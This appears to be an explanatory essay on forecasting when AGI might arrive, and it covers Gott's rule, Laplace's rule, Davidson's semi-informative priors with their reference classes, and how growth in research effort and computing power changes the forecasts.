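Gott's predictions have done well when he made many at once. Ord reports that 44 Broadway plays were running on the day the 1993 paper appeared, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within Gott's 95% range. The range also held for about 94% of the 313 world leaders in office that day. But Ord shows that the method would score well on almost anything, including human lifespans. If someone guessed every year that each person would live as many more years as they had already lived, half the guesses would be too high and half too low.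 The guesses would still be useless, because they would be much too low for children and much too high for the old.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) describes a bet offered on Gott's rule. In 1999 the physicist Carlton Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, six of them more than ten years old. The rule gave each of the six an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would die before then, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that he did not bet and that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs died before reaching twice their listed age.

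Caves argues that Gott's reasoning is sound for a process whose age nobody knows, but not once people know the age. A prediction then has to come from a prior about how long such processes last, and assuming that the present moment is unremarkable adds nothing. He concludes that Gott's rule is the best available when a process has no identifiable time scales, but that most human activities have them. AI research has several, such as the years needed to train a researcher or build a chip factory. Caves adds that watching how a process develops is usually more informative than refining the prior.

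### Why two kinds of ignorance disagree

Gott later defended the rule with a prior over the total duration, L. He began with a log-uniform prior, which *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes as fairly standard but contentious. He ruled out every duration shorter than the time already elapsed, then divided the weight of each remaining duration by L. He divided by L because a longer process contains more moments at which someone might observe it, so any particular moment is less likely. The weights are then proportional to 1/L², which leads to T/(T + t).

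Caves accepts the first step but rejects the second. A longer process contains more moments, but it is also more likely to be under way when somebody looks, and the two effects cancel exactly. Learning that a process has lasted T years should therefore only rule out total durations shorter than T. Cotton-Barratt updates the log-uniform prior in this way.

The disputed step greatly affects AI forecasts. In the table, every year of research counts as the same amount of effort, so doubling the total effort takes another 70 years.

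| Prior, after 70 years of failure | Success within 10 years | Success in the next doubling | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, shape 1 | 12.5% | 50% | 70 years |
| Pareto, shape ½ | 6.5% | 29% | 210 years |
| Log-uniform, two orders of magnitude left | 2.9% | 15% | 630 years |
| Log-uniform, six orders of magnitude left | 1.0% | 5% | about 70,000 years |

A forecaster could present any of these as the result of knowing nothing. Even shape ½ can be derived from a model. Ord describes one by the writer Nassim Taleb in which something's health drifts up and down at random until it falls below a fatal level. The survival times have a Pareto tail with shape ½, so the median remaining life is three times the present age.

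The first and last rows differ mainly because only one model adds a virtual success, not because one uses a threshold and the other uses luck. Suppose a forecaster keeps the constant yearly chance but spreads belief evenly over the orders of magnitude of the rate, down to one success in 70 million years, and adds no virtual success. The chance of success in the next doubling is then 5.2%, almost the same as in the log-uniform model. Adding the virtual success raises it to about 50%. Sevilla and Erdil mention in a footnote that a virtual success has the same effect as Gott's assumption that an observer is equally likely to look at any point in time. "Complete ignorance" therefore does not determine a single forecast, and the choice between 5% and 50% depends largely on whether the forecaster adds a virtual success, a step that cannot be checked against the evidence.

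### Is one virtual success the right number?

Sevilla and Erdil defend the virtual success with two further derivations. The first applies Laplace's rule to ever shorter trials, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman, and the result converges to T/(T + t). The second uses a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more prior probability to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. They consider only programs that print k zeros and then ones forever, and give each a prior probability roughly proportional to 1/k², which also leads to T/(T + t).

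Both derivations depend on the assumption more than they appear to. Laplace's rule already contains a virtual success however short the trials are, and 1/k² is the prior that Caves identified as the one behind Gott's rule. Sevilla and Erdil say that the virtual success artificially makes low rates unlikely, and that the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait. They recommend it as a quick rule of thumb when nobody has a better prior.

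The choice matters less when there are real successes to count. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile will have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. Their method gives 62% using the three most recent such earthquakes, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. Using fourteen earthquakes going back to 1906, their method gives 55.6% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 60.5%. AGI has no successes to count, and assuming half a virtual success instead of a whole one lowers the chance of success before the time spent failing doubles from 50% to 29%. That 29% is the same after a hundred years of failure or a thousand.

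The record of AI so far does count against the whole virtual success. A forecaster who applied the formula at the end of 1957, one year after the start, would have been 91% sure of AGI within ten years and almost 99% sure of it by the end of 2026. If this forecaster had also set aside a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, they would be 95% sure by the end of 2026 that it was impossible, only because the formula had made success so likely if AGI was possible. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the formula to look much further ahead than the period already observed, which excludes the 1957 forecast. Following that warning avoids the formula's worst results but doesn't explain why anyone should trust the same prior later on. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy instead sets the chances for early years by comparison with other technologies.

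The forecast also depends on the chosen starting date. A forecaster who thinks serious work on AGI began with the success of deep learning around 2012 has seen only 14 years of failure. The formula then gives a median wait of 14 years and a 42% chance of success within ten years, more than three times the chance it gives when counting from 1956.

### If the chance is not constant

Researchers build on earlier work, and they now have far more money and computing power than they had in 1956, so a constant yearly chance of success is hard to believe. Ord replies that the formula keeps its general form even if the chance changes a good deal over time. Suppose the chance rises in proportion to the number of years since the start, but its overall size is unknown. The result is still a Pareto distribution, but with shape 2. After 70 years of failure, the chance of success within ten years is 23%,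 and the median wait is 29 years. If the chance rises with the square of the number of years, the shape is 3, the chance of success within ten years is 33%, and the median wait is 18 years.

So a rising chance need not produce a rising hazard rate. In all these cases the forecaster's estimate for the coming year still falls as failure continues, because each year without success is evidence that the problem was harder from the start, and that evidence outweighs the growth in the underlying chance. But the reply supports only the general form of the forecast and not its numbers, since the ten-year forecast for AI nearly doubles at the first step.

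Ord finds that if the underlying chance grows faster, at an exponential rate, the distribution loses its long tail and past failure no longer implies an ever longer wait. For example, if the annual chance of success had doubled every ten years since 1956, the same flat prior over its size would give AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

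## Setting the prior from past technologies and problems

Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research because it doesn't use any information about how long research takes. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) keeps the rule's arithmetic but replaces the 50% with an estimate drawn from past technologies and problems.

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one message a year, stating how much work and computing power has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. This person knows that scientists have achieved ambitious things before, usually after a long time, but has never heard what any AI system can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign, at the end of 2020, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. His definition of AGI also requires that the AI cost no more than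 a human doing the same task.

### The four inputs

The first-trial probability is the chance of success a forecaster would have given the first trial. It reflects how hard the problem looked at the outset and affects the result more than any other input.

The more virtual successes the forecaster assumes, the less a run of failures moves the estimate away from that opening view.

The start date determines which failures count. Davidson mostly uses 1956, arguing that the lack of AGI before anyone seriously tried to build it is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards.

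The last input is the definition of a trial, which in the basic version is one calendar year of sustained effort by a research field. Davidson also defines trials by amounts of researchers' work and computing power, which raises the forecast because both have been growing fast.

If the first-trial probability is 1/X and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (X + n/v)

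Laplace's rule is the special case in which X is 2 and v is 1.

### From a first-trial probability to a forecast

With one virtual success, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(X + n) and fails with probability (X + n − 1)/(X + n). Each further failure adds one to the top and bottom of that fraction, so the chance that the next m trials all fail is:

(X + n − 1)/(X + n) × (X + n)/(X + n + 1) × … × (X + n + m − 2)/(X + n + m − 1)

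Every term cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Subtracting what remains from one gives:

chance of success in the next m trials = m / (X + n + m − 1)

At the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, and 16 remained until the end of 2036. With X = 300, Davidson's preferred value, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2%. With Laplace's X = 2 it was 16/81, or 20%. At the end of 2026 there are 70 failed years and ten remain, so the chance with X = 300 is 10/379, or 2.6%.

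| First-trial probability | Success within the first 100 years | By 2036, as seen from the end of 2020 | By 2036, as seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Nearly all of the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from having six fewer years in which to succeed. The chance of success within the next ten years has hardly changed, from 2.7% at the end of 2020 to 2.6% at the end of 2026. Seventy years of failure are little surprise to someone who expected a very hard problem in 1956. Their estimate for the coming year falls only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, whereas under Laplace's rule it falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72.

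Davidson concludes that decades of failure to build AGI cannot be the main justification for thinking it very unlikely in the near future. In his framework, a forecast below about 5% has to come mostly from a belief, formed before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Under the formula, a first-trial probability of 1/X gives a chance of exactly one-half of success within the first X − 1 years, so 1/300 means an even chance of AGI within 299 years of 1956. After 70 years without success, the median further wait is 369 years. Laplace's rule gives the same results if we assume that people had been trying and failing to build AGI since 1658.

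The first-trial probability is easy to confuse with the forecast it produces. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the framework, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that figure is the forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have meant an even chance of AGI by 1980.

### Why two of the inputs matter little

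Replacing one virtual success with half a virtual success cuts the chance of success in the next doubling of time from 50% to 29%, as the previous section showed. The same change affects the near future much less when the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300, it lowers a 2020 forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%, because 64 years of failure are few compared with the 300 the forecaster already expected. The change matters more over long periods, raising the chance that 10,000 years of effort would not be enough from 3% to 12%.

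Davidson chose his range of a half to one virtual successes by asking which updates look sensible, a test that relies on intuition but does rule out the extremes. With a tenth of a virtual success, a forecaster who starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 would drop to 1/600 after 50 years of failure. He finds this change far too large, since 50 failures would not be very surprising. With ten virtual successes, even 100 years of failure would lower the estimate only to 1/110, which he finds too small a change.

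The start date also matters little at 1/300. Starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, gives a forecast of 4.8%, and starting in 1945, with the first digital computer, gives 4.1%. The start date matters more at the more optimistic 1/50, where moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast from 12% to 19%, because the later start excludes most of the failures that had lowered the forecast.

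People have arguably wanted to automate their work since the beginning of society, so the count could start in 5000 BC. If every year counts equally, the forecast then falls to about 0.2% whatever the first-trial probability. But a year in the Bronze Age brought much less technological progress than a year in the twentieth century, so Davidson tries weighting each year by world population, by economic growth or by growth in French income per person, which he uses as a rough measure of technological progress. With these weightings, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as 139 to 220 modern years, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a forecast of about 3%.

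That leaves the first-trial probability itself. Davidson estimates it from reference classes, which are sets of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to supply a base rate. If a share P of the cases succeeded within m years, the formula can be turned round:

X = m/P − m + 1

In an example with invented figures, he supposes that a quarter of hard problems in computer science are solved after 20 years of effort. X is then 80 − 20 + 1 = 61, so the first-trial probability is 1/61.

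### Ambitious goals of serious sciences

Davidson considers the most relevant reference class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. A supplement to his report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists examples of rapid progress with their dates. If the work on DNA counts as two examples, there are eleven, with a median duration of 75 years and a mean of 78.

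| Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong nuclear force unknown (1930) | Atom bomb (1945) | 15 |
| Components of DNA not identified (1927) | Relationship between DNA, RNA and proteins understood (1957) | 30 |
| Mostly folk remedies for infections (1900) | Most of today's classes of antibiotic on the market (1962) | 62 |
| No controlled powered flight (1900) | Moon landing and jumbo jet (1969) | 69 |
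| First general-purpose digital computer (1945) | Three billion people online (2015) | 70 |
| Electron unknown (1895) | Standard Model of particle physics (1970) | 75 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain begins (1880) | Electrification complete (1960) | 80 |
| Lavoisier's definition of an element (1789) | Mendeleev's periodic table (1871) | 82 |
| Components of DNA not identified (1927) | Rapid sequencing, and editing in living cells (2020) | 93 |
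| First solar panel (1881) | Solar panels supply 2.6% of the world's electricity (2017) | 136 |
| First commercial steam engine (1712) | Steam supplies 80% of US power (1860) | 148 |

If AGI were typical of this list, its first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson treats 1/50 as an optimistic estimate and 1/300 as a conservative one. He also sets a lower bound of 1/3000, because anything smaller would mean a serious field had less than about a 3% chance of reaching one of its central aims in a hundred years.

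The list has obvious weaknesses as data. Few of the end points were goals at the starting point. Nobody in 1945 was working towards three billion internet users, and Lavoisier was not trying to draw up Mendeleev's table. The examples therefore show how long a field takes to achieve something impressive, which is easier than achieving one particular thing named in advance. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* similarly suggests that explicit goals may succeed less often than open-ended exploration. The list also makes some progress look slower than it was, because the examples about computers, electrification, solar panels and steam end with wide use instead of a working invention. Without them, the mean falls to 61 years.

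Selection bias is a more serious problem, since the list contains only successes. Davidson allows for this by cutting the conservative estimate from 1/100 to 1/300, but that only halves the chance of success in the first hundred years, from 50% to 25%. Halving would be right if one comparable project had never succeeded for every one that did. If there had been nine failures for every success, the chance would be 5% and the first-trial probability about 1/1900. The forecast for 2036, made in 2020, would then have been 0.8% instead of 4.2%.

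Nobody has counted the failures for this list, so the divisor of three is a guess. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* gives two reasons to think the bias is limited: researchers probably wouldn't sustain an effort for decades if the goal were hopeless, and most experts consider AGI feasible. The first reason is not very reassuring, because alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold. One could reply that alchemy was never a serious science, but that is much easier to say now than it would have been at the time.

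A fairer sample would start from goals that people stated before anyone knew how they would turn out. Davidson suggests collecting predictions from about 1850 to 1920 of technologies that seemed wildly ambitious, and checking how many came true. He would also like to test his whole method on a list of what people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, to see whether its probabilities would have been about right.

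### Technologies that transformed work

People sometimes object that AGI is unrealistic because it would change the world so much. Davidson uses this objection to limit the first-trial probability. AGI would be a transformative development, so its chance of arriving in a given year should be lower than the chance of any transformative development arriving that year. He assumes that history contains two such developments and that the chance of one in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. These assumptions give an upper bound of 1/130.

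The estimated rate depends heavily on the assumption about progress. If both developments had happened since 5000 BC, the rate per calendar year would be about 1 in 3,500. Weighting each year by technological progress makes the same period count as roughly 200 modern years, which raises the rate to about 1 in 100.

This class records how often society has been transformed, not how often people tried to transform it, so it is not missing a long list of failures. But deciding what belongs in it is hard. Davidson finds the class somewhat informative, though he says there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's. A rate based on two cases would halve if a historian excluded one.

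### Mathematical conjectures

The research group AI Impacts studied how long notable mathematical conjectures take to resolve. According to Davidson, it found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. He has better data for this reference class than for any other, but he gives it the least weight because he doubts that resolving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

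Unlike the list of scientific achievements, this class includes failures, namely conjectures that are still open, and AI Impacts did not pick its conjectures explicitly for difficulty. The class is probably still somewhat biased in the other direction, toward hard problems, because a conjecture proved within a week seldom has time to become notable. The 1 in 170 figure is also an average for conjectures that were still open, many of which people had already spent years trying to resolve. A first-trial probability should match the chance in the first year after someone poses a conjecture, which may well be higher.

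One academic who reviewed the report thought Davidson dismissed this class too quickly. Proving a conjecture may be neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI, but it is a breakthrough, and AGI may require several breakthroughs, so how often they occur is relevant.

### A check against predicting too much

The remaining class tests whether the method gives believable answers for other fields with transformative goals. Davidson supposes that in 2020 scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and that the expected number to arrive in the next ten years was less than 0.5. Each technology then has less than a 5% chance per decade, from which he derives an upper bound of 1/100. If the expected number is only 0.25, the bound becomes 1/300.

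By the formula above, both bounds are right for fields with about 90 years of failure. For a new field, a 5% chance in the first decade would already require a first-trial probability no higher than 1/191. The bounds also depend on how many technologies are on the list. A list of what people were still trying to build in 2020 leaves out every goal they had already reached, so it is biased in the opposite direction from the list of successes. Davidson puts very little trust in the exact figures.

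| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of serious sciences | Above 1/3000; conservatively 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
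| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and very old ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, cheap gold from lead and flying to the moon. Of these four, people have achieved only flying to the moon. They did so thousands of years after first wishing for it, though they had not been working on it for that long. Anyone who put AGI among these ambitions would choose a much lower first-trial probability.

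Davidson combines the classes by judgment rather than with a formula, and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He leans towards the higher end, with a central estimate of about 1/300. He calls all of the arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. That assessment is fair. In all the classes, the first-trial probability is far below Laplace's one-half, which alone removes most of the old rule's optimism. But the classes are much weaker evidence for choosing between 1/100 and 1/1000, and the forecast for 2036 differs sixfold between those two.

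### Holding several priors at once

A forecaster who cannot decide between 1/100 and 1/1000 can give some weight to each. Failure then lowers the yearly chance within each prior and shifts weight towards the prior under which failure was more likely. The new weight of each prior is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the chance of that failure under the prior.

Suppose the two priors start with equal weight in 1956. The first gave a 61% chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 and the second gave 94%, so the absence of AGI by then shifts their weights to 39% and 61%. The combined forecast for 2036 is 4.4%, compared with 5.2% if the weights had stayed equal. The effect is larger with a third prior of 1/10, again starting from equal weights. That prior gave only a 12% chance of no AGI by the end of 2020, so its weight drops from a third to 7%. The combined forecast is then 5.4%, compared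 with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

Davidson uses an example to explain why this shift of weights is necessary. Alex thinks a button is equally likely to make a sound on half of all presses or never to make one. He should therefore think there is at least a 50% chance that three presses produce no sound. But if he keeps the weights equal after every silent press, he gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, which makes the chance of three silent presses 42%. His beliefs contradict each other, and someone could offer him a set of bets on which he would be certain to lose.

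### When optimism lowers the forecast

One of the priors can be that AGI is impossible, and no amount of failure to build AGI counts against that prior. The table shows the result, as of the end of 2020, for a forecaster who in 1956 gave this prior a 20% chance and put the other 80% on one of Davidson's calendar-year priors.

| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | Weight on impossibility by 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2036 if the forecaster had ruled out impossibility |
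|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

Making the prior more optimistic raises the forecast up to a point, then lowers it. Someone who started at 1/10 thought that AGI would almost certainly arrive by 2020 if it could arrive at all, so when it did not, the natural conclusion was that it could not. Someone who started at 1/300 had expected a long wait anyway, so they learned little from its absence in 2020.

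Under these assumptions, the highest possible forecast is 8.2%, from a first-trial probability of 1/33. Laplace's rule leads to near certainty that AGI is impossible, like that of the 1957 forecaster in the previous section, and to only a 1.1% chance of AGI by 2036, slightly less than the 1/1000 prior gives. If the forecast starts from the end of 2026, the maximum is about 5%, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 2.0%.

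Davidson finds it implausible that a few decades of failure should convince anyone that AGI is impossible, and takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. Another response is to put less weight on impossibility, since evolution has already produced general intelligence. If the initial weight is 1% instead of 20%, the 1/10 prior ends up with about 8% on impossibility and a forecast of 17%, and the odd reversal nearly disappears. The strength of the argument against high first-trial probabilities therefore depends on how strong the case is for taking impossibility seriously.

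### The result in 2021

For his final forecast, Davidson gave initial weights of 30% each to counting trials in calendar years, researchers' work and computing power, and 10% to AGI being impossible. After accounting for the failure to develop AGI by 2020, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%. This is nearly twice the 4.2% he got by counting calendar years alone, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power are growing.

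His low estimate was 1%, for which he used a first-trial probability of 1/1000, no weight on computing power and a 20% initial weight on impossibility. His high estimate was 18%, for which he used a first-trial probability of 1/100 and mostly late start dates. He regarded both as quite extreme, because each combines several separate pessimistic or optimistic assumptions. For 2100, his central estimate was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

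These views date from 2021 and deliberately left out what AI systems could already do. Davidson acknowledged that this made the framework too optimistic about the next few years. Readers who were sure that AGI would not arrive by 2025 could count the years until then as failures in advance, which lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

### What is a first trial?

The most important input, a 1 in 300 chance of AGI in 1957, is also the hardest to interpret. Taken literally, it is far too high, because researchers had neither the machines nor the ideas for any attempt that year to succeed. Davidson agrees that nobody could have built AGI in the first three years.

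Part of this problem goes away on a closer look at the formula, in which X appears only as X − 1, the median wait that the forecaster expected at the start. Suppose the forecaster wants a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years. With yearly trials this requires a first-trial probability of 1/181, and with monthly trials 1/2161. The two look very different, but both imply a median wait of 180 years, and both give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036 as seen from 2020. If M is the median wait expected at the start, the forecast after T years of failure is:

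chance of success in the next t years = t / (M + T + t)

This formula no longer involves trials, so a forecaster who cannot attach any meaning to a first trial can still say within how many years they would have given AGI an even chance of arriving. It is Sevilla and Erdil's formula from the previous section with M added to the years of failure. The resulting curve is called a Lomax distribution. Davidson lists it among the distributions he suspects his framework cannot approximate, but his framework matches it exactly when there is one virtual success.

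The shape of the curve is still a problem, because it makes the first year the most likely one for AGI to arrive. Davidson's simplest remedy is to start counting later, for example in 1966, when success had become conceivable. He also tries a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability, adjusted so that the chance of AGI in the first hundred years stays at 25%. This makes early success very unlikely but raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The forecast rises because the hundred-year total is fixed, so the probability removed from the early decades moves to later ones, including the years between 2020 and 2036.

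This result depends on knowing only that at least one achievement is still missing. The forecast changes a lot if we know how many are missing. If each achievement follows Laplace's rule, the chance of completing them all by 2036 is 20% with one left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. These figures are the same whether there were three achievements to begin with or a thousand. As Davidson points out, 997 successes would not raise the model's probability of achieving the last three, which shows how strong the assumption of independence is. The same worry applied to the products of probabilities in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' forecast.

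In an appendix, Davidson defends the framework more generally. Even if research is nothing like a series of trials, the framework gives a probability for each year, and a forecaster can judge those probabilities directly. He argues that any other reasonable curve would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two, if the forecaster's views on the initial difficulty, what to infer from failure and how fast effort will grow stay the same. For example, if the yearly chance stayed at 1/300 despite repeated failure, the forecast would be 5.2% instead of 4.2%.

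Davidson calls this argument inconclusive, and a log-uniform prior just reaches the limit it sets. Spreading belief evenly over the orders of magnitude from one year to 10,000 years gives AGI a 50% chance in the first hundred years, as does a first-trial probability of 1/100. Seen from 2020, the log-uniform prior gives a 4.4% chance by 2036, about half the 8.9% from the 1/100 prior. He could fairly reply that the log-uniform prior also gives AGI a 25% chance in its first ten years, which is not sensible for a hard problem.

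The framework cannot make good use of an upper limit on difficulty. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the difficulty falls within a range of twenty orders of magnitude, and counts each order of magnitude as a trial. Because the framework's prior has a long tail, it can keep the chance of exceeding the range down to 10% only by putting more than half of the probability in the first three orders of magnitude. If the forecaster is 95% sure, more than half of the probability falls in the first order of magnitude. Davidson recommends a log-uniform prior in such cases, and Cotton-Barratt starts from the same prior.

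### Whether one probability is enough

Several academics reviewed the report, including Alan Hájek, Jeremy Strasser and the economist Robin Hanson. In his reply to Hájek and Strasser, Davidson gave a longer answer to the objection to treating research as a series of trials. Hanson began *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them throughout. The contrast matters here because the report's most important number depends on a guess about how many failed projects a list leaves out, although Davidson's summary warns that the choice is highly subjective.

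Another reviewer called the report the most serious attempt at the question so far and thought its central estimate about as reasonable as any other, but would not have bet money on it. The reviewer objected to using a single probability at all. A person may give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they know is fair and to a coin they know nothing about, and the difference between those situations is lost in the number. A weighted average of several priors loses the same information. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of priors, each with its own degree of confidence, and to choose actions that limit how much one could later regret them.

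Davidson replied that he had wanted to begin with the simplest version, and that comparing decision rules would require knowing what each action is worth. He gave an example in which two rules lead to opposite decisions from the same forecast. Preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. AGI is far on four of five equally credible views. Preparing is worth 0.6 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises the average does not prepare. Someone who wants to limit their worst regret does prepare, because they could lose 2 by not preparing and only 1 by preparing.

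The reviewer also worried about what the model leaves out. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, for example, the forecaster should reset the inputs after each one. The reviewer added that a government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from getting AGI first. Davidson accepted that he had probably missed some considerations and said that readers should take the result as one perspective. When an online critic described the academic reviews as strongly negative, Davidson answered that the reviewers had objected to excessive precision and to relying on a single probability, but had not said the estimate was too high or too low. That is true of this review, but the reviewer doubted that any single figure is meaningful, so the review doesn't support Davidson's estimate either.

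Another worry is that the method would also assign sizable probabilities to absurd events, such as someone finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would differ, because no serious science is looking for the stone, people began looking long ago, and a forecaster should give far more weight to its being impossible. The reply works, but it means that sensible results depend on the forecaster's judgement rather than on the formula.

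Davidson's framework has no rule for how much to lower its central estimate of 1/300 when the goal changes from AGI to superintelligence. The estimate rests mainly on the record of serious sciences, which he thinks is less relevant to superintelligence than to AGI, so it does not carry over unchanged. He admits that his way of choosing inputs might not respond to small changes in the definition of the goal, and that even for large changes the adjustment would be highly subjective.

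## From difficulty to dates: how fast effort grows

To turn a prior over difficulty into dates, a forecaster must also assume how fast people will spend effort. Treating each calendar year as one trial assumes a steady pace, which is far from true of AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power that developers use to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

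### Turning effort into years

Suppose people have spent a total effort of z₀ without success, and the problem could take at most y. Under the log-uniform prior, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is ln(z/z₀) / ln(y/z₀). If total effort grows by a constant percentage, it reaches z₀e^(gt) after t years, where g is the continuous growth rate. The logarithm turns this exponential growth into a straight line:

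chance of success within t years = gt / ln(y/z₀)

Every year adds the same probability, so a log-uniform prior over difficulty becomes a uniform prior over dates. The prior over dates ends after ln(y/z₀)/g years, when effort reaches the upper limit y.

If people instead spend a fixed amount c each year, total effort after t years is z₀ + ct, and the formula becomes:

chance of success within t years = ln(1 + ct/z₀) / ln(y/z₀)

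Each new year now adds a probability of roughly c / ((z₀ + ct) ln(y/z₀)), which falls as total effort grows. Once the total has doubled, a year adds half as much probability as it did at the start.

The table applies both formulas to a problem with six orders of magnitude of possible difficulty left.

| Growth in total effort | Time to a tenfold increase | Probability added each year | Time to the upper limit |
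|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 years | 6.6 points | 15 years |
| 50% a year | 5.7 years | 2.9 points | 34 years |
| 11% a year | 22 years | 0.8 points | 132 years |
| 4% a year | 59 years | 0.3 points | 352 years |
| Fixed yearly effort, after 70 such years | 630 years | 0.1 points, halving after 70 years | 70 million years |

These are probabilities as seen from today. If effort grows steadily, the hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in the next year given that superintelligence has not yet arrived, rises over time. When effort grows 2.5-fold a year, the hazard rate starts at 6.6% and reaches 13% after seven and a half years, when half of the range has been ruled out.

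The first and fourth rows describe equally hard problems, yet one forecaster expects an answer within 15 years and the other may wait 350. For anyone this unsure about difficulty, the forecast date depends mostly on how fast effort grows.

### Counting researchers and computing power

Davidson brought growth into his framework by changing what counts as a trial. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years that people have spent on AI, so going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts the same as going from 100,000 to 101,000. He justifies the use of percentages with a model of research by the economist Charles Jones, in which the level of technology, A, rises at this rate:

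dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects the productivity of new research. Davidson takes φ to be below 1 because in the twentieth century exponential growth in the number of researchers produced only roughly constant percentage growth in technology. If the starting level is small enough to ignore, A is then proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ), so each 1% rise in researcher-years raises technology by a fixed percentage. He also assumes that each 1% rise in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and admits that this is not a trivial claim.

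When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year. Davidson used 4.3% as a normal rate, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used 11%, based on the growth in published papers. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many trials as about 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 years up to 2020 count as 159 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means a median wait of 299 typical years. The chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, is therefore 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4% when using calendar years.

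The forecast doubles instead of rising 2.5-fold because past failures also count for more. This offsets more of the gain for optimists, so with a first-trial probability of 1/50, the switch raises the forecast only from 12% to 16%. The normal rate is also disputable. Using 8.6%, the high end for individual fields, lowers the 8% to 5.1%.

In the other version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To convert between computing power and research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, 44-fold in seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

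Computing power still counts for more, because it has doubled so often. By his estimates, its price fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, while spending on the largest system rose from a notional $1 to the $4.6 million spent training OpenAI's language model GPT-3. At his conversion rate, that growth counts as about 193 typical years. From 2020 to 2036, he expected the price to fall another hundredfold and spending to reach either $100 million or $100 billion. The period would then count as 37 or 69 typical years, giving a 7% or 12% chance of AGI, respectively.

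His central figure of 15% is higher because he averaged this result with three models based on the computing power of brains and evolution. Two of those models start so late that they exclude nearly all of the failure before 2020.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
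| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

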